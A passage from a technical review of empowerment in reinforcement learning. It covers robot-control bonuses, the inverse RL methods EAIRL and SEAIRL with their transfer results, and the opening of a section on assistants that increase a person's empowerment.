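For robots, neural networks replace the value table and the exact inverse model. The *empowered actor-critic* uses the action bonus. Besides a policy and value networks, it learns an inverse model and a model of the dynamics. It needs the dynamics model because each update draws new actions from the current policy, and the stored experience doesn't record where those actions would have led. *Actor-critic with intrinsic empowerment* uses the state bonus and can be combined with any reinforcement learning algorithm. The experiments used SAC.

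Leibfried and colleagues tested both methods against three standard algorithms, DDPG, PPO and SAC, in the physics simulator MuJoCo, using ten random seeds. Both methods learned faster at first on three pendulum tasks. Early gains on harder tasks were uneven. The action bonus helped on the four-legged Ant, while the state bonus helped SAC on the one-legged Hopper and on the Humanoid. By the end of training, the empowered actor-critic beat DDPG and PPO on every task except Hopper, but it was not consistently better than SAC, and adding the state bonus to SAC didn't always help.

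Leibfried and colleagues explain the mixed results by noting that a reward may favour states with low empowerment, so that the two signals partly conflict. This is plausible, but they didn't measure empowerment in the states that the rewards favoured. Another explanation, suggested by the comparison with entropy, is that SAC already had most of the benefit. The two bonuses also had different weights. The empowerment weight was λ = 0.01, chosen in trials on two of the tasks. The original SAC gives entropy a weight of 1, which is equivalent to λ = 0.1 at the reward scale of 10 used here. Some of the difference between the methods may therefore come from how strongly each one rewarded randomness.

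### Counting only effects on an object

If the measured outcome includes the robot's own body, the arm's movement reveals which action was taken, so empowerment can be high even when the arm touches nothing. *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by measuring only the object on the table. Its bonus is the mutual information between an action and the object's next state. This is zero until the robot can affect the object, so the bonus distinguishes states even in a simulator without noise.

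For the same reason, the bonus is hard to learn. A robot that moves at random rarely touches anything, so empowerment is zero in nearly all its early data. Dai and colleagues therefore began training with a curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent when the object moves in a way its model didn't predict. Once these prediction errors passed a threshold, which meant the robot was moving the object, the weight shifted from curiosity to empowerment. They expected curiosity alone to reward knocking a box off the table, and empowerment to favour pushing or lifting it, since those results are easier to predict.

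In the lifting tasks, the robot earned task reward only when it held the object above a set height. The bonus had a weight of 0.01, and lifting a box to 5 centimetres earned 2 points per step, so the bonus mattered mainly while the task reward was still zero. On a simulated Fetch arm, PPO without a bonus stayed near zero with a box, a cylinder and a sphere. Learning was faster with curiosity and empowerment combined than with either of two novelty bonuses, both on the Fetch arm and on a PR2 robot lifting a box. The combination's advantage was larger for the cylinder and the sphere, which roll away easily. The robot learned to pick up the standing cylinder from above only with the empowerment bonus, and with curiosity alone it knocked the cylinder over first.

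The lifting tests give fairly direct evidence that empowerment helped, because one of the novelty bonuses was the same curiosity signal without empowerment. The evidence from a pick-and-place task is harder to interpret. Dai and colleagues compared their method with hindsight experience replay, which learns from failed attempts by treating wherever the object ended up as if it had been the goal. That method soon levelled off at a success rate of about 0.5, and none of its ten runs reached 0.6. Half the goals were on the table, so a robot could succeed half the time by pushing the object. The empowerment method was slower at first, but three of its ten runs learned to lift the object and reached a success rate of about 1. The two methods also used different learning algorithms, so empowerment may not account for all of the improvement.

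The choice of outcome also gave the robot a hint about the task. The bonus contained no goal, but Dai and colleagues chose to consider the object and ignore the arm's position. This hint provided much less information than a full reward for each stage of grasping and lifting, though more than a general measure of influence would.

### Empowerment before the task begins

The bonus no longer conflicts with the reward if the agent pursues empowerment first and reward afterwards. In the grid-world experiments by Schneider and colleagues, the objective after pre-training contains no bonus, so pre-training can't change which policy is best. It can affect only how quickly the agent finds a good policy and whether it gets stuck before finding one.

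A fixed horizon caused difficulties here. Pre-training helped less when the horizon was very short, and it also helped less when the horizon was too long. With 32 steps, the map was nearly flat. Schneider and colleagues replaced the single horizon with a discounted sum over many:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H}\delta^k\,\mathcal{E}_{k+1}(s)$$

where H is the length of the episode and δ is a discount, which they set to 0.95 throughout. Results varied little with δ, so they no longer had to find the right horizon for each world.

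How much pre-training helped depended on the learning algorithm. The gains were clearest for REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that adjusts the policy from the total reward of whole episodes, and for a basic actor-critic, which improved less than REINFORCE. Each was fine-tuned in 835 runs that together covered every possible goal. PPO showed no clear improvement and no harm. For DQN, which learns the value of each action, Schneider and colleagues describe faster learning and better final performance, but elsewhere in the paper they call the differences for PPO and DQN "comparatively minor."

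They suggest that empowerment steadies learning much as the variance reduction already built into PPO and DQN does, so it would add less to those algorithms. The experiment can't separate this from other explanations because the training setups also differed. PPO and DQN received images that included the goal and trained on randomly chosen goals, while REINFORCE and the actor-critic received only the agent's position and trained on one goal at a time.

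The tests also suited empowerment because they covered goals all over the grid, and a central cell is a good place to wait for a goal that could be anywhere. As in the theorem by Ji and colleagues, this advantage could disappear if all the goals were in one corner.

### Choosing among proposed actions

Another way to keep empowerment out of the reward is to apply it only when the agent picks an action. Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, adapted a technique from language models, which generates N candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The robot's policy, trained by SAC on the task reward, proposes 256 actions, and the agent chooses among them by an empowerment score:

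$$\ln\frac{p(s'|s,a)}{p(s'|s)}$$

The probabilities come from two learned models, only one of which takes the action as an input. Kobayashi evaluates the score at the predicted next state and adds a correction that keeps it from becoming negative. Without that correction, the score is an estimate of d(a), the quantity in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm that measures how distinctive an action's results are. The method therefore favours identifiable actions and doesn't directly seek high-empowerment states.

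A bonus in the reward affects behaviour only after the value function has learned about it. This selection step affects behaviour immediately, so the strength of empowerment can be changed from one episode to the next. At one extreme, the step picks a proposed action at random, and at the other it always picks the action with the highest score. The "extended" version has a parameter that varies the selection smoothly between these extremes without changing the number of candidates, so the computing time also stays constant.

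Kobayashi first compared nine settings on two simple tasks, with 50 random seeds. In one task, a pole on a cart started upright and the agent only had to keep it there. Performance fell as the selection put more weight on empowerment. In the other, the agent had to move a point from a random position to a goal, and performance rose with the weight on empowerment. All scores came from the trained policy without the selection step, so the differences reflect the experience each setting collected. Exploring hurt performance in the cart task because the agent started in the right place, and exploring took it away from the states it needed to practise.

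On three harder tasks, each with eight seeds, the extended method drew a new setting at random for every episode. It outperformed the other methods with the two-legged Cheetah. With the Walker, always choosing the highest score was best and the extended method came second. With a four-legged robot, ignoring empowerment gave the best final result, although the extended method learned faster early on. A fixed setting halfway between the extremes did poorly overall. The extended method's advantage may come from mixing cautious and exploratory episodes as much as from empowerment. Kobayashi didn't test a similar mixture with another exploration score.

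### Safer navigation

All these methods use empowerment to learn a given task. Daubt and Redder had a different purpose, which was to make a robot safer when its reward mentions only the distance to a target. In this setting, they want the bonus to change the policy. Their method, C-STEP, multiplies the task reward by an empowerment term instead of adding the two:

$$r(s)=e^{-\text{distance to target}}\;\log\big(c\,V_{\text{free}}(s)\big)$$

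V_free is the volume the robot can reach within a fixed time without hitting anything. It depends on velocity as well as position, since a robot flying fast towards a wall has fewer collision-free paths than one hovering in the same place. The reward is positive only if V_free is greater than 1/c, so a smaller c makes the robot demand more room. (Daubt and Redder give this threshold as c, but their formula implies 1/c.)

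With multiplication, a bit of empowerment has no fixed value. At any distance from the target, moving 0.69 metres closer doubles the task reward, which raises the product as much as doubling the logarithm would. The empowerment term therefore has less effect when the robot is far from the target and more as it approaches.

The first test was a maze with a short, narrow path and a longer, wide one. A simulated ball trained on the distance reward took the narrow path and collided more often. With the empowerment term, it learned to take the wide path. As in the example of the two workplaces, adding empowerment changed the choice to an option with a lower reward, but here the change reduced collisions.

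The second test used a simulated drone that had to get past an obstacle whose width and position varied. Daubt and Redder evaluated one trained agent for each setting on 100 maps:

| Training reward | Success rate | Average time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 82% | 6.56 s |
| With empowerment, c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 s |
| With empowerment, c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 s |
| With empowerment, c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 s |

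The drone with c = 0.5 took 16% longer than the one without empowerment but spent 86% less time within 10 centimetres of an obstacle. With c = 1, the reduction was 73%. The drone trained on distance alone also had some reason to avoid collisions, because a crash ended the episode, so it could earn no more reward.

A difference of 17 maps in 100 is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of maps. But training the same method twice can produce quite different agents, and Daubt and Redder trained only one agent per setting, so they couldn't measure that variation. They also didn't compare C-STEP with a simple penalty for flying close to walls or with established methods for safe reinforcement learning, and they didn't test it on real drones. The results show that empowerment can serve as a safety term when the reward lacks one, though a term written for that purpose might work as well or better.

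The formula could also reward a drone for staying away from a target in a tight space. If V_free near the target is below 1/c, the logarithm is negative, and multiplying it by a growing task reward makes the total more negative as the drone gets closer.

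## Learning a reward from demonstrations with an empowerment regulariser

The methods for robot control all started from a hand-written reward. A learner that has only demonstrations must first infer the reward, and since many rewards explain the same behaviour, an empowerment term might help it choose among them. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) built an algorithm called EAIRL on this idea in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They tested its learned rewards after moving a wall in a maze and after disabling two legs of a walking robot. The rewards remained useful in both tests, while rewards learned without empowerment did worse. But EAIRL uses empowerment in two places, with quite different effects.

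### From demonstrations to a reward

EAIRL builds on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It assumes that people choose better courses of action more often than worse ones, but not always. In a deterministic world, the probability of a trajectory τ is

$$p(\tau)=\frac1Z\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

If two routes have total rewards of 3 and 2, a demonstrator takes the better one e ≈ 2.7 times as often. The learner fits the reward function that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. Each update raises the reward along demonstrated routes and lowers it along routes that the current reward makes likely. The normaliser Z is hard to compute because it sums over every possible trajectory.

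Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid computing Z by training a policy alongside the reward. In their method, AIRL, a discriminator tries to tell demonstrated steps from the policy's own steps:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a|s)}$$

The only part to learn here is f. Training pushes D towards 1 for demonstrated steps and towards 0 for the policy's steps. The policy then receives the reward

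$$\hat r(s,a,s')=\ln D-\ln(1-D)=f(s,a,s')-\ln\pi(a|s)$$

Suppose the demonstrator turns right at a junction 80% of the time and the policy only 20%, and both reach the junction equally often. The best discriminator outputs 0.8 for a right turn, so the policy's reward for turning right is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Its reward for turning left is −1.39. Once the policy also turns right 80% of the time, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for both turns and the reward is zero.

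At that point e^f equals the demonstrator's probability of taking the action. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the logarithm of this probability is the advantage, the amount by which the value of an action exceeds the value of the state. An advantage is a poor reward to reuse in a changed environment. In the five-cell corridor, suppose the demonstrator earns a reward of 10 per step in cell 5 and always moves right. If we ignore entropy for simplicity, moving right has an advantage of zero in every cell, and moving left has a negative advantage. If somebody then rewires the motor so that "right" moves the agent left, an agent that starts in the middle and maximises the advantage will keep choosing "right" and end up in cell 1.

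Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward term g and a shaping term made from a second network h:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

Only the discriminator's training constrains h. If the world is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g provably recovers the true reward and h the optimal value function, each up to a constant. Of the two, only the value function depends on the old dynamics, so one can discard h and reuse g. In the rewired corridor, g still rewards being in cell 5, and a newly trained agent learns to press "left".

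The proof requires that g not depend on the action. In a deterministic world, the state and action together determine the next state, so a reward term g(s,a) can include any shaping term, which h can then cancel. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) confirms that the full ambiguity returns in this case. Fu and colleagues tested both versions on a small problem with 16 states and random transitions. The state-only version recovered the true reward, while the state-action version learned a shaped advantage. After they changed the transitions, a policy trained on that advantage did only slightly better than random.

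Qureshi and colleagues object that state-only rewards are too limited. For example, a reward for walking usually penalises large torques, which are actions. They wanted a reward r(s,a) that could express this penalty and still transfer, and they hoped empowerment would make this possible.

### Why a potential alone leaves the best policy unchanged

EAIRL replaces the free network h with an estimate of empowerment, Φ. The added term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is potential-based shaping, the subject of a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Over a whole trajectory, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

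$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

This holds for any bounded Φ. The policy doesn't choose the starting state s₀, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

In the example of the robot with two workplaces, the first workplace had no empowerment and the second had 2 bits. With γ = 0.9, the robot gains 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from the potential when it moves from the first to the second. It then loses 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 at every later step, and the discounted sum of these losses is also 1.8. The potential therefore adds no net reward for moving, whereas an ordinary bonus of 2λ per step could make the move worthwhile.

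Ng and colleagues also proved, conversely, that any other change to the reward, except rescaling it by a positive factor, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to some cases where the dynamics are partly known.

The cancellation requires the sum to continue indefinitely. If it stops after h steps, γʰΦ(s_h) is left over, and the agent gains by finishing in a state of high potential. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) models people who plan only a few steps ahead, and its variant of AIRL sets the shaping term to zero to keep this remainder out of the reward.

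### EAIRL's four networks

EAIRL trains an inverse model q(a|s,s'), an empowerment network Φ(s), a reward r(s,a) and a policy π(a|s) at the same time. The inverse model's loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual action.

The empowerment network's loss follows Mohamed and Rezende's, with the policy π in place of their separate network for action probabilities:

$$x=\ln q(a|s,s')-\ln\pi(a|s)-\Phi(s),\qquad l=|x|\ \text{or}\ x^2$$

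Here the temperature β is 1. Qureshi and colleagues tried both versions of this consistency loss and found similar performance.

The reward comes from a discriminator like AIRL's, with

$$f(s,a,s')=r(s,a)+\gamma\Phi'(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where Φ' is an older copy of Φ that changes only every few rounds, to keep training stable. The discriminator's training adjusts r but leaves Φ alone. The policy, finally, maximises the discriminator's reward and is also supposed to reduce the consistency loss, which has the regularisation weight λ.

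In each round, the current policy collects trajectories, and the algorithm updates the inverse model, then Φ, then the reward and finally the policy. Only the discriminator uses the demonstrations, while the other networks learn from the policy's trajectories.

Qureshi and colleagues use K = 1 throughout, so EAIRL measures the effect of single actions rather than sequences of actions. A walking robot's one-step empowerment covers only what its joints can do in a single time step, so it is a poor measure of where the robot could walk.

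The network also estimates less than the maximum, because it estimates the effective empowerment of the current policy. Suppose a state has two actions with different results, so that q identifies both with certainty, and the policy uses one of them 90% of the time. Then ln q − ln π is 0.11 for the common action and 2.30 for the rare one. With the squared loss, Φ converges to the weighted average, 0.33 nats or 0.47 bits. The state's empowerment is 1 bit, which Φ would reach only if the policy used both actions equally often.

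### What the potential does to the learned reward

For a fixed reward, the shaping theorem guarantees that Φ doesn't change the best policy. But EAIRL learns the reward while Φ is in place, and the reward adapts to it. Suppose training ends with a policy that matches the demonstrator in a deterministic world. Then f must equal the advantage, which is r_true + γV\*(s') − V\*(s), where V\* is the optimal value function. Subtracting the empowerment term gives

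$$r(s,a)=r_{\text{true}}(s,a)+\gamma\big[V^*(s')-\Phi(s')\big]-\big[V^*(s)-\Phi(s)\big]$$

The learned reward is therefore the true reward plus a shaping term with potential V\* − Φ. This term is harmless in the training environment. In a new environment, the same action leads to a different s', but r(s,a) still contains the potential of the old s'. The reward is safe to reuse under any dynamics only if Φ equals V\* up to a constant, because the shaping term is then constant too. AIRL's network h can learn V\*, but EAIRL's Φ can match it only by luck, because empowerment, unlike V\*, doesn't depend on the demonstrator's goal.

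In the corridor, V\* rises steadily towards cell 5, where it is 100. One-step empowerment is only 1.58 bits in the three inner cells and 1 bit at both ends, so subtracting it hardly changes V\*. After the rewiring, the expected total of this reward from the middle is −3.2 for going to cell 1 and −29.7 for going to cell 5, so an agent that maximises it goes to the wrong end, as it did with the plain advantage.

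The potential selects one reward from the many that fit the demonstrations, which AIRL with an action-dependent reward fails to do. However, its basis for selecting that reward is unrelated to what the demonstrator wanted, so it doesn't explain why EAIRL's rewards transfer well, if they do.

The older copy Φ' also has a small effect. When Φ' differs from Φ, the added term isn't exactly potential-based, and the agent receives an extra γ[Φ'(s') − Φ(s')] at each step. This extra term disappears once Φ stops changing.

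### What the consistency loss does to the policy

Qureshi and colleagues state that their policy maximises empowerment as well as imitating the demonstrator. To derive this, they subtract the absolute consistency loss from the policy's reward:

$$r_\pi=r(s,a)+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)-\alpha\ln\pi(a|s)-\lambda|x|$$

where α is the weight on entropy. They then assume that x is positive, which lets them remove the absolute value. At λ = 1, the weight they used for learning rewards, the two possible signs lead to different results:

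| | x positive | x negative |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment terms | γΦ(s') | γΦ(s') − 2Φ(s) |
| Inverse model | −ln q | +ln q |
| Policy | +(1 − α) ln π | −(1 + α) ln π |

If x is positive, Φ(s) cancels and γΦ(s') remains. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the remaining term is equivalent to a bonus of Φ(s) in every state the agent visits, as Qureshi and colleagues intended. But ln q has a minus sign, so the agent also gets more reward for actions to which the inverse model assigns low probability, which is the opposite of what empowerment favours. Qureshi and colleagues treat this term as part of what they call entropy regularisation and don't discuss its sign.

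If x is negative, the inverse model's term has the right sign for empowerment, and ln q − ln π appears as it does in the action bonus of Leibfried and colleagues. But the remaining potential terms, γΦ(s') − 2Φ(s), amount to a penalty of Φ(s) in every state, which gives the agent a reason to avoid empowered states.

Φ is trained on the same loss, and an absolute error is smallest at the median, so after training x should be positive for about half the samples and negative for the rest. The bonus and the penalty then roughly offset each other. If Φ fitted perfectly, x would be zero everywhere and the consistency loss would have no effect. Φ(s) cancels only when λ = 1. At λ = 0.001, the weight used in the imitation tests, 99.9% of Φ(s) remains.

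The training procedure in the paper applies the gradient of the loss directly to the policy instead of subtracting the loss from the reward. Qureshi and colleagues say that this "would undoubtedly yield the same results," but the example with two actions suggests that the results differ. In that example, x is −0.22 for the common action and 1.98 for the rare one. Subtracting |x| from the reward lowers the rare action's reward more, so the policy favours the common action even more strongly. Reducing the loss directly has the opposite effect. It makes the rare action more likely and the common one less likely, which brings x closer to zero for both, until the policy uses them equally often.

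With the squared loss, we can say exactly what the direct method does. For actions sampled from the policy, with q and the visited states held fixed, the average gradient satisfies

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla x^2\big]=2\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(a|s,s')-\ln\pi(a|s)\big]$$

Φ(s) drops out because it is the same for every action in a state. The expression on the right is the variational lower bound on the one-step information, so each update increases the policy's effective empowerment in the states it already visits. The update considers only the current step, so it does not steer the policy toward states with higher empowerment.

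In a noise-free simulator, this bonus should be close to an entropy bonus, like the action bonus of Leibfried and colleagues. EAIRL makes it even closer by training the inverse model on squared error, which fits only the predicted action and not the uncertainty around it. If the model is accurate and has a fixed spread, ln q is almost constant, so the bonus ln q − ln π just rewards randomness in the policy.

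All this assumes that the update reduces the loss. As printed, both the policy objective and the algorithm add λ times the loss to an objective that the policy maximises, so the update would increase the loss. The plus sign may be a misprint, because the accompanying text says that the policy minimises the loss and the formula for r_π has a minus sign. Implemented as printed, the update would make the policy more repetitive and lower its effective empowerment.

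### How a different policy changes the reward

A policy that the consistency loss keeps more varied than the demonstrator never quite matches the demonstrations. The discriminator can then still tell the two apart, and this affects the learned reward. Let d_E(s) and d_π(s) be the shares of time that the demonstrator and the policy spend in state s. The best discriminator has

$$f=\ln\pi_E(a|s)+\ln\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)}$$

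If the demonstrator visits a state twice as often as the policy does, f is higher there by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whichever action the agent takes. This second term rewards the agent for being where the demonstrator tends to be, which could still be useful when the old actions no longer work. In the rewired corridor, it would favour cell 5.

In a related explanation, Qureshi and colleagues argue that a policy that only imitates settles into a narrow range of behaviour, which provides little data for learning the reward outside that range. Empowerment keeps the policy from settling too early, so the reward is learned from more varied data. This is plausible, but it would apply equally to an entropy bonus or anything else that keeps the policy varied. The benefit is also limited. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the time spent in each state depends on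 the dynamics, so rewards built from such ratios partly reflect the training environment.

### The transfer tests

Qureshi and colleagues tested transfer in two tasks from the AIRL paper by learning a reward in one environment and then using it to train a new policy in a modified version. In the first task, a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant" learned to run forward and then lost the use of its two front legs. Without them, it has to turn to face the direction of travel instead of running sideways as a healthy ant can. In the second, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and the opening in the central wall moved to the other side after the reward was learned.

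The table gives mean scores and standard deviations over five random seeds. Higher is better, and the expert is a policy trained on the true reward.

| Method | Crippled ant | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 432.7 ± 14.4 | −4.98 ± 0.29 |
| EAIRL | 348.4 ± 43.2 | −7.01 ± 0.61 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 175.5 ± 27.3 | −8.07 ± 0.50 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | 46.1 ± 14.4 | −19.28 ± 2.03 |

On the ant task, EAIRL reached 81% of the expert's score, compared with 41% for state-only AIRL. This difference is several times larger than the variation between seeds. In the maze, EAIRL led state-only AIRL by only about one point, and both scored well below the expert. EAIRL beat AIRL with a state-action reward by a large margin in both tasks.

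Fu and colleagues had obtained somewhat different results with AIRL. In the maze, their state-only version scored −8.82, almost as good as the −8.45 of a policy trained on the true reward, so empowerment could improve little there. On the disabled ant, it scored 130.3, which is 41% of the true-reward policy's 315.5 and the same share as in the later test. The ant experiment is therefore the main evidence for EAIRL.

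Part of EAIRL's advantage on the ant may come from using a reward that depends on actions as well as states. Qureshi and colleagues report that ants trained on the state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over, because that reward contained no penalty for large torques. EAIRL's reward could include this penalty, but so could state-action AIRL's, so it doesn't explain EAIRL's lead over that method. The two methods differ in both the potential and the consistency loss, and no experiment in the paper removes one while keeping the other.

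An experiment with Φ as the potential and λ = 0 would show what the potential does alone. Another could keep AIRL's free network h and add only the consistency loss. The most informative comparison might be AIRL with a stronger entropy bonus and no empowerment. While learning rewards, EAIRL gave entropy a weight of 0.1 and the consistency loss a weight of 1.0. If the consistency loss acts mostly as an entropy bonus, EAIRL pushed its policy towards randomness much more strongly than its entropy weight suggests.

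Qureshi and colleagues also tested how well the policies imitate the demonstrator when the environment doesn't change. Each method received 20 demonstrations. GAIL, an earlier adversarial method, learns a policy but no reusable reward.

| Method | Half Cheetah | Ant | Swimmer | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2139.8 | 935.1 | 76.2 | −100.1 |
| GAIL | 1880.1 | 738.7 | 50.2 | −116.0 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | 1826.3 | 645.9 | 49.5 | −118.1 |
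| EAIRL | 1870.1 | 641.1 | 49.6 | −116.3 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 121.1 | 271.3 | 33.2 | −134.8 |

EAIRL, GAIL and state-action AIRL performed about equally well, except that GAIL did better on the ant task. These scores are weak evidence about empowerment because the consistency loss had a weight of only 0.001 here, compared with 1 in the transfer tests. Qureshi and colleagues lowered the weight to make the policy converge faster, which suggests that the larger weight slowed imitation.

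### Adding sub-tasks

*Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo and Seo, 2022) extends EAIRL to demonstrations with several sub-tasks, such as grasping a block, lifting it and carrying it to a goal. Its method, SEAIRL, gives the policy, the reward, the inverse model and the potential an additional input c for the current sub-task. The demonstrations have no sub-task labels, so a fifth network infers c from the preceding states and actions. The policy's update has a minus sign before the consistency loss, as follows from the argument.

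Yoo and Seo call their potential "situational empowerment":

$$\Phi(s,c)=\max_{w,\,q}I^{w,q}(A;S'\mid s,c)$$

where I^{w,q} is the variational bound. In their model, the next state depends on the current state and the action but not on the sub-task. The channel is therefore the same for every c, and so is its capacity. Taken as a maximum, situational empowerment is just ordinary one-step empowerment. The trained Φ can still differ between sub-tasks because it follows the current policy, which behaves differently in each.

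They compared SEAIRL with GAIL, EAIRL and DIGAIL, which infers sub-tasks but doesn't learn an explicit reward for them. The Fetch task is to pick up a block and move it to a target, with both in random positions. MT10 consists of ten manipulation scenarios. In ML5, the agents learned from demonstrations in five scenarios and then had to adapt to five changed ones. The success rates, averaged over 100 episodes, were:

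| Method | Fetch | MT10 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| DIGAIL | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| EAIRL | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| SEAIRL | 0.97 | 0.82 |

On the transfer task ML5, SEAIRL succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 72% for the best earlier method and 20% for GAIL. The additional input made little difference on two simpler walking tasks. On Hopper, SEAIRL scored 3,631 and EAIRL scored 3,616. On Walker, they scored 7,213 and 7,339 respectively.

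The MT10 results show that combining sub-tasks with an explicit reward worked much better than using either without the other, but not that empowerment was necessary. Yoo and Seo credit empowerment with putting the rewards of different sub-tasks on a comparable scale, and their plots of the rewards before and after normalisation are consistent with this. But they didn't test a version with sub-tasks, an explicit reward and AIRL's free shaping term, which might have worked just as well.

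### Later evidence on transfer

Several later papers retested AIRL, and their results complicate the comparison with EAIRL. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) replaced AIRL's policy training algorithm with SAC and found that AIRL performed poorly "even after tremendous tuning." With a single demonstration, it reached 19% of the expert's return on Half Cheetah and at most 1% on three other tasks. On the disabled ant, two other methods with state-only rewards scored 141 and 146, not much better than AIRL's original 130.

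Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, could not retrain the altered ant with rewards from an AIRL variant that reuses old data. He noted that Fu and colleagues had shrunk two of the ant's legs and enlarged the other two, and that these proportions may have favoured their result. Results from a single altered body are therefore weak evidence about how well either EAIRL or AIRL transfers in general.

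The choice of training algorithm may matter more than the shaping term. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) learned the reward with PPO, which trains only on fresh data, and then used SAC to train a policy in the new environment. They tested this combination on three maze changes, the disabled ant and an ant with legs twice as long, with five seeds each. Without any empowerment term, the resulting policies came close to those trained on the true reward in every case. Using SAC to learn the reward gave poor results. State-only AIRL's low score on the disabled ant in EAIRL's tests may therefore reflect how well the new policy trained, as well as what the reward left out.

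Zhang and colleagues attribute SAC's failure to its entropy bonus. They argue that the bonus leaves a term in the learned reward that depends on the old policy, and so on the old dynamics. If so, EAIRL's consistency loss should cause the same problem to the extent that it works like an entropy bonus. Yet EAIRL transferred much better than state-action AIRL. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because SAC differs from PPO in more than its entropy bonus and neither paper varied entropy alone.

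Zhang and colleagues describe EAIRL's transfer results but didn't rerun the algorithm, and neither did Ni and colleagues. Yoo and Seo ran it as a baseline for their own tasks, but not on the crippled ant or the maze. AIRL is still used with its free shaping term. *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, applies it to households' consumption data. The reward in that work may depend on actions, namely changes in consumption, so the shaping term can't guarantee that the reward would remain valid under different conditions.

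### More evidence in place of a regulariser

Another way to resolve the ambiguity is to collect demonstrations in more than one environment. A single demonstration in the rewired corridor would show that the demonstrator wants to be in cell 5 rather than to press the "right" button. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that under earlier theory, two sufficiently different sets of dynamics could be enough. That theory assumed full knowledge of the demonstrator's policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that its conditions don't guarantee transfer when the learner has only a finite set of demonstrations, and gave an algorithm with guarantees for that case.

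Villin and colleagues let the learner choose where to ask for the next demonstration. The learner first goes through each available environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is good enough to guide the choice. It then asks for demonstrations in whichever environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. Villin and colleagues prove that the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, however many environments there are. In their experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

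The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the method requires more prior knowledge than EAIRL, which uses a neural network. It also requires an expert who can demonstrate the task under each set of dynamics. This is realistic when a laboratory can change an object's friction or weight, but harder when unforeseen damage changes the dynamics.

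## An assistant that empowers a person without learning their reward

More demonstrations can narrow down what a person wants, but an assistant often has to act before it has seen them. In an assistance game, the standard model of this situation, a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows, and the assistant infers it from the person's behaviour. In *AvE*, Du and colleagues proposed an assistant that skips this inference and instead increases the person's empowerment, so that the person's actions have more influence on what happens next, whatever their goal is.

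### The case against guessing the goal

Du and colleagues give the example of a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers that they want door B and opens only that one. A robot that increases the person's empowerment would open both B and C. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

The assistant may infer the wrong goal, for example because it models people as more rational than they are or because the true goal is missing from the list it considers. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) cites earlier arguments that people's goals change and that observers can't identify them, and so avoids relying on an assistant to learn those goals.

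An assistant that correctly infers a person's goal must still decide how much to do itself. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot that knows the person's destination could clear the way or carry them there. Empowerment favours clearing the way, because being carried doesn't increase the person's influence through their own actions.

An assistant that maximises empowerment ignores evidence about the person's goal, even when that evidence is clear. Whether this is better than inferring the goal depends on how often inference fails and how much time the person loses when the assistant could have inferred the goal correctly but didn't try.

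### Blocks and a lunar lander

Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment to any reward the assistant already has, for example for avoiding collisions:

$$R(s)=R_{\text{original}}(s)+\lambda\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s)$$

Their first test was a grid world in which blocks trap a simulated person, either in a corner or in the centre. The person heads straight for a goal cell but can't move the blocks. The assistant can move them but doesn't know the goal. To measure empowerment, it samples 1,000 trajectories and takes the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of person and blocks. The rival assistants keep a probability for each candidate goal and update it after every move the person makes. Each cell of the table gives the success rate over 100 trials and the average number of steps in the successful ones:

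| Assistant | Person in corner | Person in centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.30 |
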